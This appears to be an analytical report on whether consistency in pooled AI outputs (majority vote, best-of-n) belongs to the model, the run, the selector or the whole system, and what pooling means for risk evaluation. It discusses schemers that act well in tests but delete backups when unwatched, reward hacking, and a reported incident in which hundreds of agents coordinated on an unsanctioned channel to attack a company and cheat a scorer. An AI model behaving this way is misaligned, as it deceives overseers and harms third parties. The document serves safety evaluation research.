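Suppose a harness takes a majority vote of 101 replies to decide whether to delete an old file. It deletes the file 98% of the time, although the model answers "delete" in only 60% of single replies. The extra steadiness might belong to the model's weights, to a single run, to the selector that picks the winner, or to the whole system. Which one it belongs to affects what to expect when an engineer changes or removes one of these parts.

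### The model

The case for crediting the model is that counting votes adds no information about the file. The weights, prompt and sampling settings already determine which answer is most probable, and the harness only identifies it. Similarly, averaging a hundred readings from a noisy thermometer gives a steadier number, but the temperature is a fact about the room. Two engineers who wrote separate vote-counting programs and drew enough samples would get the same answer from the same model, but might get a different answer from a different model.

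Suppose a model is asked whether to delete a file, and it usually answers "delete" but sometimes "keep". Unlike a thermometer's readings, which are inaccurate reports of one true temperature, the "keep" replies are not inaccurate reports of a hidden "delete". If the harness acted on any one of them, the file would survive. The model's most probable answer determines the outcome every time only if something counts the replies. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives a majority of heads in 98% of sets of 101 tosses, but the chance of heads on each toss is still 60%.

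The harness also determines which feature of the answers matters. Suppose the question is how many days to keep an old file before deleting it. The model answers 0 with probability 0.4, 30 with probability 0.3, and 365 with probability 0.3.

| Rule for combining many samples | Result |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0 days |
| Median | 30 days |
| Mean | about 118 days |

With enough samples, each rule gives almost the same result every time. All three results come from the same answer distribution, yet one system deletes the file at once and another keeps it for nearly four months. Repeatability alone can't show which result is the model's real view, or whether it has one.

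Sometimes the spread of answers is useful. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), a LessWrong critique of the study by Hägele and colleagues, pointed out that the best strategy in many games is random. Suppose a model plays rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%. A majority vote over enough samples would make the system more repeatable, because it would play rock every time, but the same opponent would then win every round.

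There is therefore a good case that the lean towards "delete" belongs to the model, but the harness turns that lean into near certainty. The case is stronger when the model's answers are already close to unanimous, since voting then changes little.

### The single run

Weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until a program runs it. Pursuing a goal also requires later actions to depend on earlier ones, as when an agent finds that a backup failed, records the failure and therefore keeps the original file. Samples drawn in parallel can't depend on one another in this way, because each is generated without access to the others. On this view, only a causally connected run can pursue a goal, which rules out both the weights alone and an average over separate runs.

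This view explains how an agent can be purposeful in every run and still vary greatly between runs. Suppose an agent must repeatedly choose between deleting and archiving. At the start of each run, it picks one of two aims with equal probability, freeing space or preserving records, and then takes the matching action 99% of the time. Another agent faces the same choices but tosses a fair coin at every step.

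| Agent | Two steps in one run match | The same step in two runs matches |
|---|---|---|
| Picks an aim and follows it | 98% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin at every step | 50% | 50% |

Comparing the same step across runs can't distinguish these agents, which is a problem for using error-incoherence as a measure of purpose. Anthropic's blog post about the study describes incoherent AI as unpredictable and self-undermining, but an agent undermines itself within a single run, and the measure compares separate runs.

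A member of the study's team accepted part of this criticism in a reply to RobertM, saying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the team studied. The team member added that they had not studied a separate property, whether the errors within a single transcript are highly correlated.

A later reply to RobertM from the team argues that when variance dominates a model's errors, any goal it wasn't trained to pursue will not be consistent across instances or across time. High variance supports the claim about instances. The reply supports the claim about time by citing the finding that error-incoherence increases with the length of a run, but this finding also comes from comparing separate runs. An agent that picked a different aim at the start of each run would show high variance even if it followed that aim faithfully to the end.

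Giving the run all the credit also has problems. Another commenter on the critique argued that a system with randomly chosen objectives would be unstable, because it might choose a different objective today if it lost enough information about what it did yesterday. If the agent with two aims lost its records every night, it would follow the same aim for five days in a row only one time in 16. The coherence of a long run therefore depends on its record, and the harness usually stores that record and selects what goes back into the prompt.

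What counts as one run can also be unclear. When Meyerson and colleagues' system solved the million-move puzzle, each model call made only one move, so the causally connected process was the harness's loop, with the model as one part of it.

Patterns that appear across runs are also hard to attribute to any one run. If a coding model tampers with the tests in nearly every run on a certain kind of task, the tampering most likely comes from the weights and similar prompts that the runs share.

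### The selector

In best-of-n, changing the selector can reverse the result even when the model stays the same. In the earlier example, with five samples per decision, the system deleted the file 8% of the time with the cautious selector and 99% of the time with the space-saving one. The selector's ranking may be more useful than the model's usual answer for predicting what such a system will do.

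A selector's influence also builds up over a series of decisions. Suppose an agent frees space once a day by deleting logs or compressing images, and its model chooses each with probability 0.5. A harness draws five samples a day, and its selector picks compression if any sample does. The agent compresses images on 97% of days, and the probability that it does so 20 days in a row is 0.53. Without the selector, that probability would be about one in a million. The model has no preference between the two methods, so the long-term policy comes from the selector.

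However, a selector can choose only from what the model produces. Unit tests for a sorting program, for example, can reject bad programs but can't write a good one. Four yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of 16 programs, while writing a working program takes far more information. If the agent completes a difficult repair, the preference for a working result may come from the tests, but most of the skill comes from the model.

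Many selectors also have nothing resembling a purpose of their own. A list of unit tests reflects the aims of the people who wrote it and has no effect unless the harness runs it. When the selector is a second call to the same model, the model's weights do produce the ranking, but in response to a different prompt from the one that produced the samples. An engineer could then reverse the system's choices by rewriting the grading prompt, without changing the weights.

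### The whole system

A process must act coherently to complete a task with many connected steps. If it keeps undoing its own work, for example, it will not finish moving an archive to a new drive, however good its individual decisions are. If the archive arrives intact, the coherence must have been somewhere in the process that moved it, even if no single sample could have moved it alone.

A comment on the critique by RobertM applies this argument to future AI. According to the commenter, useful long-term planning requires coherence, and it matters little whether that coherence comes from the model itself, the harness, later training or a different design. Even a data centre full of brilliant AI systems would have to work together towards long-term goals to achieve much.

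The argument is persuasive for systems that have already completed long tasks. It is weaker support for predicting that future systems will complete them, since a system might remain incoherent and fail. The coherence also only has to cover the task. A system that makes a million correct moves in a disk puzzle has to keep track of the disks, but it does not need any aim that lasts beyond the final move.

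It is also unclear where the system ends. The archive can't be moved without electricity, but nobody would count the power company as part of the agent. A better boundary includes the parts that make the actions fit together, such as the record of progress, the rule for resolving disagreements and the checks that catch mistakes. It can also include people. If a user reviews every proposed deletion and rejects those that conflict with earlier ones, part of the coherence comes from the user.

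Another commenter on the critique suggests two terms that help explain why people disagree about large systems. Relative coherence is how well a system coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements could achieve. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together. Suppose one system archives ten files a day and never reverses a decision, while another archives 10,000 and later reverses 500. The small system has more relative coherence because none of its work is wasted, but the large one gets far more done. The commenter agrees with survey participants who judged Google less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, even though it is much more capable now.

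### When a collection counts as an agent

Philosophers who study organisations face a similar question about whether a group can have aims of its own. List and Pettit, whose impossibility theorem explains why separate majority votes can conflict, defend the idea that some groups do. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives at least three conditions that an agent must meet:

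- **Representation:** it has states that encode how things are, which act as beliefs.
- **Motivation:** it has states that encode how it would like things to be, which act as desires or goals.
- **Action:** it can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

A company can meet these conditions. Its accounts and reports describe its situation, its plans set goals, and its staff act on both. The pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, and List argues that even people who cooperate may not form one. When workers strike together, they produce a joint effect, but the agents are still the individual workers.

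List's argument for taking group agents seriously is based on explanation. Economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do by attributing goals and beliefs to them. List concludes that if we can't explain a group's behaviour well without doing this, we have a provisional reason to think the group really is an agent. This holds even if the group's members disagree, as long as we still need the explanation.

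This standard separates simple voting systems from more elaborate ones. The rule "return the most common of five answers" fully explains what a vote does with five replies about a file, so attributing goals to the group adds nothing. It is harder to avoid mentioning a goal when explaining a system that keeps records for months, detects that the archive drive is full, finds another drive and returns to its original plan. That system as a whole could still be an agent even if some of its samples voted against each step.

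The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding test, under which something is an agent if treating it as one reliably predicts its behaviour. List regards successful prediction only as evidence that the three conditions hold. The difference matters for pooled outputs because random individual behaviour can produce orderly totals. Becker's households spent their money at random, but treating them as a single shopper with stable preferences would have predicted their average demand perfectly.

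Group agency also gives the clearest case in which coherence, or the lack of it, belongs only to the whole. List points out that the members' views can determine the group's views even when the group's view on each question isn't a simple function of the members' views on that question. In extreme cases, the group holds a view that no member holds. The premise-based vote on the safety device, for example, approved a plan that all three employees opposed. If a harness uses that procedure and deletes a file that every sample would have kept, the decision can't belong to any of the samples. A majority vote on a single question is different, because the winning answer is always one that some samples gave.

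List also distinguishes parts from causes. People are parts of a group agent, but they are usually only causes of an AI system, which they design and put into operation. The samples in an ensemble are more like the members of a group, because the pooled answer depends directly on them. The engineer who wrote the harness is more like the designer of an AI system.

But samples are unusual members of a group. An employee has views before a meeting and can argue about the result afterwards, while a sample may last only for one reply. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, of how individuals bring their intentions into line with one another. Independent samples agree because they come from the same distribution, not because they adjust to one another.

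### The extended mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offered another way to draw the boundary in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. Under their parity principle, a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when it happens outside.

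The principle supports including the harness. If a network compared several attempts internally and returned the most common result, most people would call that result the model's answer. A program that makes the same comparison outside the network does the same job, so on this view its location shouldn't matter.

Clark and Chalmers count only some useful objects as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because it is always at hand, he can easily find what he needs in it, and he trusts it without checking. A majority vote that a product applies to every reply meets similar conditions, but a vote that a researcher adds for one benchmark does not.

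The main objection comes from the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who argue that something can affect a thinking process, even constantly, without becoming part of it. Similarly, a harness may make a model's behaviour steadier without becoming part of the model, even if the two work closely together.

Otto's case also differs from an ordinary vote in who controls the process. Otto decides to open his notebook, reads it and acts on what he finds. In an ordinary vote, the harness controls when the model runs, and the model's separate replies may contain no sign of the vote. An agent that launched several copies of itself, read their answers and chose between them would be closer to Otto. Because there may be no central user to whom the harness belongs, the extended mind thesis supports crediting the combined system more strongly than crediting the model.

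### Treating an aggregate as one individual

Economists often simplify an economy by treating it as one representative person who makes the best available choices. Alan Kirman argued in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) that this shortcut has no sound general justification. Even when the representative's choices match the population's combined choices, the representative may react to a new policy differently from the real population. The representative may even prefer one of two situations when every real individual prefers the other.

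The warning about reactions to change applies to majority votes. A harness that deletes a file in 98% of votes looks like an individual that very strongly prefers deletion. Suppose the underlying model answers "delete" 60% of the time, and a small change to the prompt lowers this to 48%. The table compares this model with one that answers "delete" 98% of the time in single replies, after a change that shifts its odds by the same factor.

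| System | "Delete" before the change | "Delete" after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 101 samples from the first model | 98% | about 34% |
| One sample from the second model | 98% | about 97% |

The two systems look the same until the prompt changes. The majority vote then reverses its decision, because its near certainty came from a modest lead among the individual votes, while the second model hardly changes its answers. Repeating the original test more often would not reveal this difference, so an engineer would have to look at the individual votes or change the test conditions.

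The same problem can affect other conclusions drawn from pooled answers. A utility function fitted to averaged choices may predict new averages well but fail to predict how one run will respond when a conversation changes its circumstances. Such averages are still useful to someone who needs to forecast the average, but Kirman's criticism means that a good fit is weak evidence for a single decision-maker with those preferences.

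### Four tests for deciding

The arguments suggest four practical tests. These tests are original to this report, not an established method, and they can give different answers about the same system.

One way to test whether the consistency depends on the aggregator is to act on one sample instead of pooling several, while keeping the model, prompt, tools and records the same. In the 60–40 example, two majority votes of 101 samples each agree 96% of the time, but two single samples agree only 52% of the time, so the model can't produce the other 44 percentage points of consistency alone. If consistency hardly falls without the aggregator, the case that it belongs to the model is much stronger.

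The comparison must remove only the aggregator. If the engineer also deletes the agent's notes, the result will mix the effect of voting with the effect of memory.

An engineer can test whether a system's consistency comes from the model's answer distribution or from an outside scorer by reversing the scorer's ranking while keeping the model, then restoring the scorer and replacing the model. If the system's choices change with the scorer, as they did when the cautious selector replaced the space-saving one, most of the preference comes from outside the model. If they change with the model, the preference is probably in its answer distribution. Both changes may affect the choices, especially when one model rarely produces the answer that the scorer ranks highest. For a majority vote, the engineer can instead change the counting rule, as in the example of how many days to keep a file.

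**Is the consistency present when the system acts, and across linked decisions?** Pooling answers can affect a deletion only if it happens beforehand, as in a vote, and not if a researcher averages the answers a week later. An agent that samples only one answer acts without the pooling that Mazeika and colleagues used to fit their utility functions.

The second half of this test requires looking at several decisions together. An engineer can collect the answers that led to one action and check whether they contradict one another, then follow the run to see whether later actions undo earlier ones.

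Who can remove the coherence depends on where it comes from. An engineer may be able to end a majority vote by changing one setting, but a customer of a product with a built-in vote cannot. An agent with permission to edit its own harness could also change the number of votes or remove the vote. If the coherence is in the weights, removing it requires retraining or replacing the model.

This last test helps identify who has control, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. List argues that people can be responsible for what an AI system does if they knowingly operate it, authorise its use or design it. But their combined responsibility may be less than a person would bear for the same act, leaving a "responsibility gap". He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can act as a moral agent or someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial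 Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that designing moral AI is too demanding a requirement and that there are other ways to check a system's quality.

### Applying the tests

The table shows how the tests apply to five kinds of system. "Linked decisions" means decisions that must fit together for the system to achieve its aim.

| System | Without the aggregator | Source of the preference | When the system acts | Across linked decisions | Who can switch it off |
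|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | No aggregator to remove | Model, prompt and the run's record | Present if the run has it | Possible, because later steps can use earlier ones | Whoever controls the model, prompt or record |
| Outside majority vote | Falls back to the model's own spread | Model's most common answer, plus the counting rule | Present if the vote comes first | Not guaranteed | Engineer who runs the harness |
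| Best-of-n with an outside scorer | Falls back to the model's own spread | Mainly the scorer, within the limits of the samples | Present if selection comes first | Possible if the scorer judges whole plans | Whoever controls the scorer or harness |
| Product that samples in parallel | Falls if pooling supplied it, but customers can't test this | Hard to tell from outside | Present in each reply | Not guaranteed between requests | Developer |
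| Model trained on its votes | Remains in single samples | Model, after training | Present in each sample | Not guaranteed | Whoever can retrain or replace the weights |

The outside vote and the vote-trained model can give almost identical results on one question but differ sharply without the harness. In the earlier training example, "delete" rose from 60% of single samples to 98% after five rounds, and the chance that two single samples agreed rose from 44% to 96%. The majority votes caused this change, but it persists without them, so the consistency now belongs to the trained model, even if the answer it learned is wrong. List makes a similar point about parents, who help to make their children who they are, even though an adult child is an agent distinct from them.

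For the parallel-sampling product, the answer depends on whether the name refers to the whole product or only to the model inside it. A customer can reasonably call the product consistent, because every reply is pooled from several samples, but only someone with access to single samples can judge the model.

Coherence is most divided among the parts of the system in best-of-n sampling. Suppose a scorer gives higher scores to plans that preserve files, and a model writes a working plan of this kind in 10% of its samples. With 50 samples, at least one working plan appears more than 99% of the time. The scorer supplies the steady preference, the model supplies the plan, and the harness supplies the 50 attempts. The system as a whole reliably preserves files as long as the scorer recognises working plans, but the model alone does not.

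The system that solved the million-move puzzle counts as coherent because it kept to its aim across a very long chain of linked decisions. That coherence is only partly due to the model's weights, since engineers supplied the strategy and could have ended the coherence at any time by turning off the voting.

A harder case is an agent that, without being told to, runs five copies of itself and takes a vote before deleting anything. Blocking the copies would make its decisions less consistent, so their consistency depends on the aggregator. But if the agent calls a vote in nearly every run, the habit of calling one is a feature of the model. An engineer could check this by removing any mention of voting from the prompt, leaving the agent able to run copies, and counting how often it still calls a vote before an irreversible action.

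## What pooling changes in a judgement of agentic risk

Pooling changes how an agent is likely to fail, and therefore what kind of danger it poses. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI systems' failures on long, complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post about the study, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

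The prediction comes mostly from measurements of single runs, but anyone who deploys an agent can remove much of the variation between runs by taking a majority vote across them.

### Why failures might look like accidents

The main evidence comes from Hägele and colleagues, who grouped questions by average reasoning length and computed the error-incoherence (the share of error that comes from variance) for each group. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models.

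To control for difficulty, the researchers also split the attempts at each science question by length, as they did with the coding runs. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. But a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a larger budget helps a model go back and correct its mistakes.

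The findings on model size are weaker. On a general-knowledge test, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the increase was noisy.

In a more artificial experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Each network then had to follow its own predicted steps. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right destination sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

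Hägele and colleagues expect variation to persist because errors build up over a run unless something corrects them, and because it is hard to make a system with many possible behaviours pursue a single goal. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. To show this, they split bias into two parts:

BIAS = BIAS_MESA + BIAS_SPEC

BIAS_MESA is the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective. BIAS_SPEC is the gap between the training objective and what the developers intended. Suppose developers reward an agent for freeing disk space but forget to penalise the loss of needed files. Better training would make the agent delete needed files more consistently. The researchers therefore conclude that work on badly specified goals and reward hacking has become relatively more important.

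### Objections and revisions

RobertM's critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that a ratio doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1 on error-incoherence, and RobertM doesn't find that reassuring. A member of the team replied that this would still be a better position, because any goal the model wasn't trained to pursue would be less consistent. Both points can be true. The score may help predict what a failure will look like, but estimating risk also requires knowing how often failures happen and how much harm they do.

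RobertM also disputes the claim about model size. In the study's results for Gemma 3, a family of Google models, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

The link with reasoning length has held up better, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, longer attempts at a question would vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. The correlation would still hold, so a forecaster can still expect long runs to vary more, but the objection weakens the claim that long reasoning itself makes models incoherent.

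A more serious objection is RobertM's argument that the study assumes away schemers, meaning models that behave well during testing and pursue a hidden goal later. The team replies that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. RobertM points out that such a model would look friendly during the measurements, with only incoherent errors. Suppose a model makes random slips in 1% of its test runs but always deletes backups when it detects that nobody is watching. Its tests would give an error-incoherence of 0.99. The team is right that the definition covers schemers, but the experiments can't rule them out.

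Variation can also be deliberate, as in games where the best strategy is random. A capable agent might vary its methods to avoid detection. If it obtains money by fraud in one run and by theft in the next, scoring the runs by method will show variance, while scoring them only by whether the agent took the money will show bias.

One commenter on the critique defends the study's relevance, arguing that if AI systems become generally capable before they acquire the right goals, a strong model with a wrong goal should know the best way to achieve it and so fail the same way each time. Scattered failures are then some evidence that this isn't happening. The optimiser experiment points in the same direction, but RobertM replies that the smaller networks were off target because they lacked ability, which is different from having a wrong goal. That seems right, and it makes the experiment weak evidence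 about what a highly capable agent would do.

The team has since revised its blog post, which now uses "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. The post also acknowledges that the method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can measure about hidden objectives. The member who proposed the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency" agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. The revised paper keeps the prediction about accidents.

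The frontier models in the study date from 2025, and newer agents can complete much longer tasks. The finding about long runs may still hold for them, though the exact figures could differ.

### What remains when deployers vote

Voting removes scattered mistakes and leaves the ones that most samples share. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions. On 980 of them, each sample has a 5% chance of choosing a harmful action. On the other 20, which expose a weakness in the model, that chance is 90%.

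| | Harmful actions, one sample | Harmful actions, vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 980 ordinary decisions | 49 | 1 |
| 20 decisions that expose the weakness | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 67 | 21 |
| Share caused by the weakness | 27% | 95% |

The vote prevents more than two thirds of the harmful actions. It also lowers error-incoherence from 0.72 to 0.06, so the remaining failures look systematic. In this example, the prediction about accidents fits the single-sample agent much better than the voting agent, although both use the same model.

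A systematic failure doesn't necessarily indicate a wrong goal. For example, the samples might all misread the same date format. Deployers would need to look at what the remaining failures have in common before deciding whether they serve a goal.

When a single decision is between a harmful and a harmless action, Condorcet's formula gives the chance that a majority vote picks the harmful one. Under best-of-n, the chance depends on the selector. If it always picks the harmful action when one is available, a single harmful sample is enough for that action to be returned. If it always picks the harmless action when one is available, the harmful action is returned only when every sample is harmful.

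| Harmful in one sample | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 | Best of 25, selector favours harm | Best of 25, selector avoids harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | almost 0 | 22% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 0.9% | under 0.0001% | 93% | almost 0 |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | almost 100% | 0.0003% |

A selector doesn't have to be malicious to favour harm. The space-saving selector in the file example would delete files that somebody needs.

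The figures for voting assume only two possible answers. With more, a harmful action can win with a minority of the samples. If 30% of samples delete a needed file and the rest are split evenly among seven ways of keeping it, deletion wins a vote over many samples, unless the harness counts all seven as "keep the file".

### Which threats voting reduces

Accidents are the threat that voting reduces most. If an agent has a 10% chance of a harmful mistake at each decision, a vote of five cuts that to 0.9%. An agent that makes 1,000 such decisions a day would still cause about nine accidents, down from 100, so the deployer may need more votes or some other check. The vote must also come before the action, since many actions can't be undone.

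Steady pursuit of a wrong goal is different, because a majority vote can turn a weak tendency into a persistent one. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten harmful steps in a row, and at each step the model chooses the harmful option 60% of the time, regardless of its earlier choices.

| Samples per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 25 | 19% |
| 101 | about 80% |

With enough votes, the system usually completes the plan, which the model's own variation would almost always interrupt if there were no voting. The table applies to models that decide afresh at each step. Some models may instead follow through on a harmful plan once they start, and for them voting adds less persistence than the table shows.

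Voting can also hide a warning sign. If 40% of samples refuse to take an action, a user who sees single runs will soon notice the refusals. With a majority vote over 25 samples, the system refuses only 15% of the time. A harness that records every vote, and alerts someone when many samples disagree with the winner, would keep that information.

A schemer is a harder case because all the samples see the same situation. If there are clues in it suggesting that nobody is watching, every sample can respond to them. The samples would then all misbehave without communicating, and voting would not help.

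Rare catastrophic acts can arise in two ways that need different tests. Suppose an agent takes a catastrophic action in one decision out of every 10,000 on average. If every decision carries this small risk at random, a majority vote of five samples reduces it to about one in 100 billion. But if one situation in 10,000 triggers the action in every sample, voting leaves the risk at one in 10,000. Testers can detect the random risk by repeating a single prompt, but they can find the trigger only by trying many different situations.

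Selection can also make a rare act more likely, because an attacker can draw many samples and keep the most harmful one. To judge the risk of misuse, an evaluator therefore needs to know the most harmful result from many attempts, rather than how often a single run fails, which is the relevant measure for accidents.

### How evaluators count runs

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, averages many runs. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators run the agent six times on each task and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those levels. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions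 on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fit uses the observed success rate on each task, so one lucky run doesn't count as full success.

An average success rate is a suitable measure of an agent's reliability, but it can combine very different results across tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Pooling whole runs would mainly affect the mixed third. Some of the consistent failures might have been bad luck, since an agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all six runs.

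Pooling could lengthen a time horizon without changing the model. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and each run could only be right or wrong, a large majority vote would solve nearly every task that single runs solve more than half the time. The 80% horizon would then rise almost to the 50% horizon, which would not change. With five attempts and a perfect way to check the results, a system would have a 50% chance of completing a task that single runs complete 13% of the time.

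METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would be more useful for judging the risk of rare failures. It says measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons follow similar trends. This extrapolation is about success on software tasks and can't show how often an agent does something catastrophic.

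A METR run measures the scaffold (METR's word for a harness) as well as the model. Evaluators choose the scaffold before the main test and adjust it to remove spurious failures. If the scaffold samples several actions at each step and picks one, every "single run" already includes pooling.

Developers often report the best of several attempts when they test for dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit concerned with AI risk, covers the documents published with eight developers' models:

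| Developer and model | Repeated attempts in the comparison |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | pass@5 on long questions about virology |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | pass@12 on hacking challenges |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10–50 attempts on cybersecurity tests, 50 on tests for deceptive alignment |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | none mentioned |

These models are no longer the newest, and the developers may have changed their methods since. The comparison mentions no majority votes.

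Reporting pass@k makes sense for dangerous abilities because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. But this reasoning assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. That is reasonable for a hacking challenge, where the agent must retrieve data that proves it broke in, but less so for virology, where a novice who receives five different answers may not know which is right. Pass@5 is then an upper limit on how much five answers help, and the average score of single answers may be closer to what a novice would get.

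For harmful tendencies, the number of runs matters as much as how evaluators combine them. At the usual 95% confidence level, six runs without a harmful action are compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. Evaluators need about 300 such runs to lower that limit to 1%.

European rules call for developers to look for the upper end of what a model can do. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, defines "model elicitation" as work that enhances a model's capabilities and propensities so that evaluators can measure the full range it is likely to reach. The Future of Life Institute summarises one of the code's appendices as requiring methods that match the abilities of potential attackers and the model's expected use. The examples include changing the scaffold and the amount of computation at the time of use, and majority voting and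 best-of-n change both.

The European Commission also lists large enough samples and repeated tests under different conditions as ways to show that a result is sound. Developers must keep a description of how their model fits into AI systems and how the software components feed into one another. A built-in vote would belong in that description, but the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, receives the description only on request. The code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and that the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

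### Many agents without a vote

Tests of separate runs can miss what agents do when they communicate. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

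The agents shared discoveries instead of having an aggregator count their answers. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, some of which others passed on. The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Independent samples in a vote can't divide up work this way.

According to the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one agent recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part. Its refusal only left the group with one fewer member, whereas a harness that required unanimity would have blocked the action.

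In the incident, hundreds of agents worked for several days towards the common goal of obtaining passing scores by cheating, which doesn't fit the picture of AI failures as scattered accidents. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed primarily motivated by learning how the automated scorer worked. This looks more like the reward hacking that Hägele and colleagues said would remain a problem than like the pursuit of a goal unrelated to training. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

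The incident shows that tests of isolated runs would be a poor guide to agents that can find a way to communicate. One incident can't show how often agents will organise themselves like this, though. Most of the activity came from a single internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the investigators had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse the transcripts.

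### What an assessment should report

Two models with the same average rate of harm can behave very differently once a deployer pools each model's outputs. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of acting harmfully in every situation, while model B always acts harmfully in one situation out of ten and never in the others.

| | One sample | Vote of five | Best of five, selector favours harm |
|---|---|---|---|
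| Model A | 10% | 0.9% | 41% |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If an assessment reports only the 10% average, readers can't distinguish them. If it lists the number of runs and harmful actions for each situation, readers can estimate the effect of other ways of pooling. Single-run counts also require fewer samples than pooled ones. Testers would need about 110 five-sample votes on average, or 550 samples, to see a failure that occurs in 0.9% of votes, while the underlying 10% tendency shows up about once in ten samples.

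If people will use the pooled system, the assessment should still test it directly, because the estimate depends on the samples being independent and on how the harness groups answers. The report should name the aggregator and state how many samples it draws, how it handles ties, whether it pools before or after the agent acts, and what any selector rewards. An engineer can then repeat the test with the aggregator switched off or the selector reversed.

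The risk also depends on whether users can apply their own aggregator. A developer might show that its product, with a built-in vote, takes a harmful action in only 0.9% of cases. But if the developer also sells direct access to the model, a customer can skip the vote and draw 25 samples, with a 93% chance that at least one is harmful. The assessment should therefore state whether customers can obtain single samples, how many they can draw, and whether any safeguard applies to each sample or only to the final answer.
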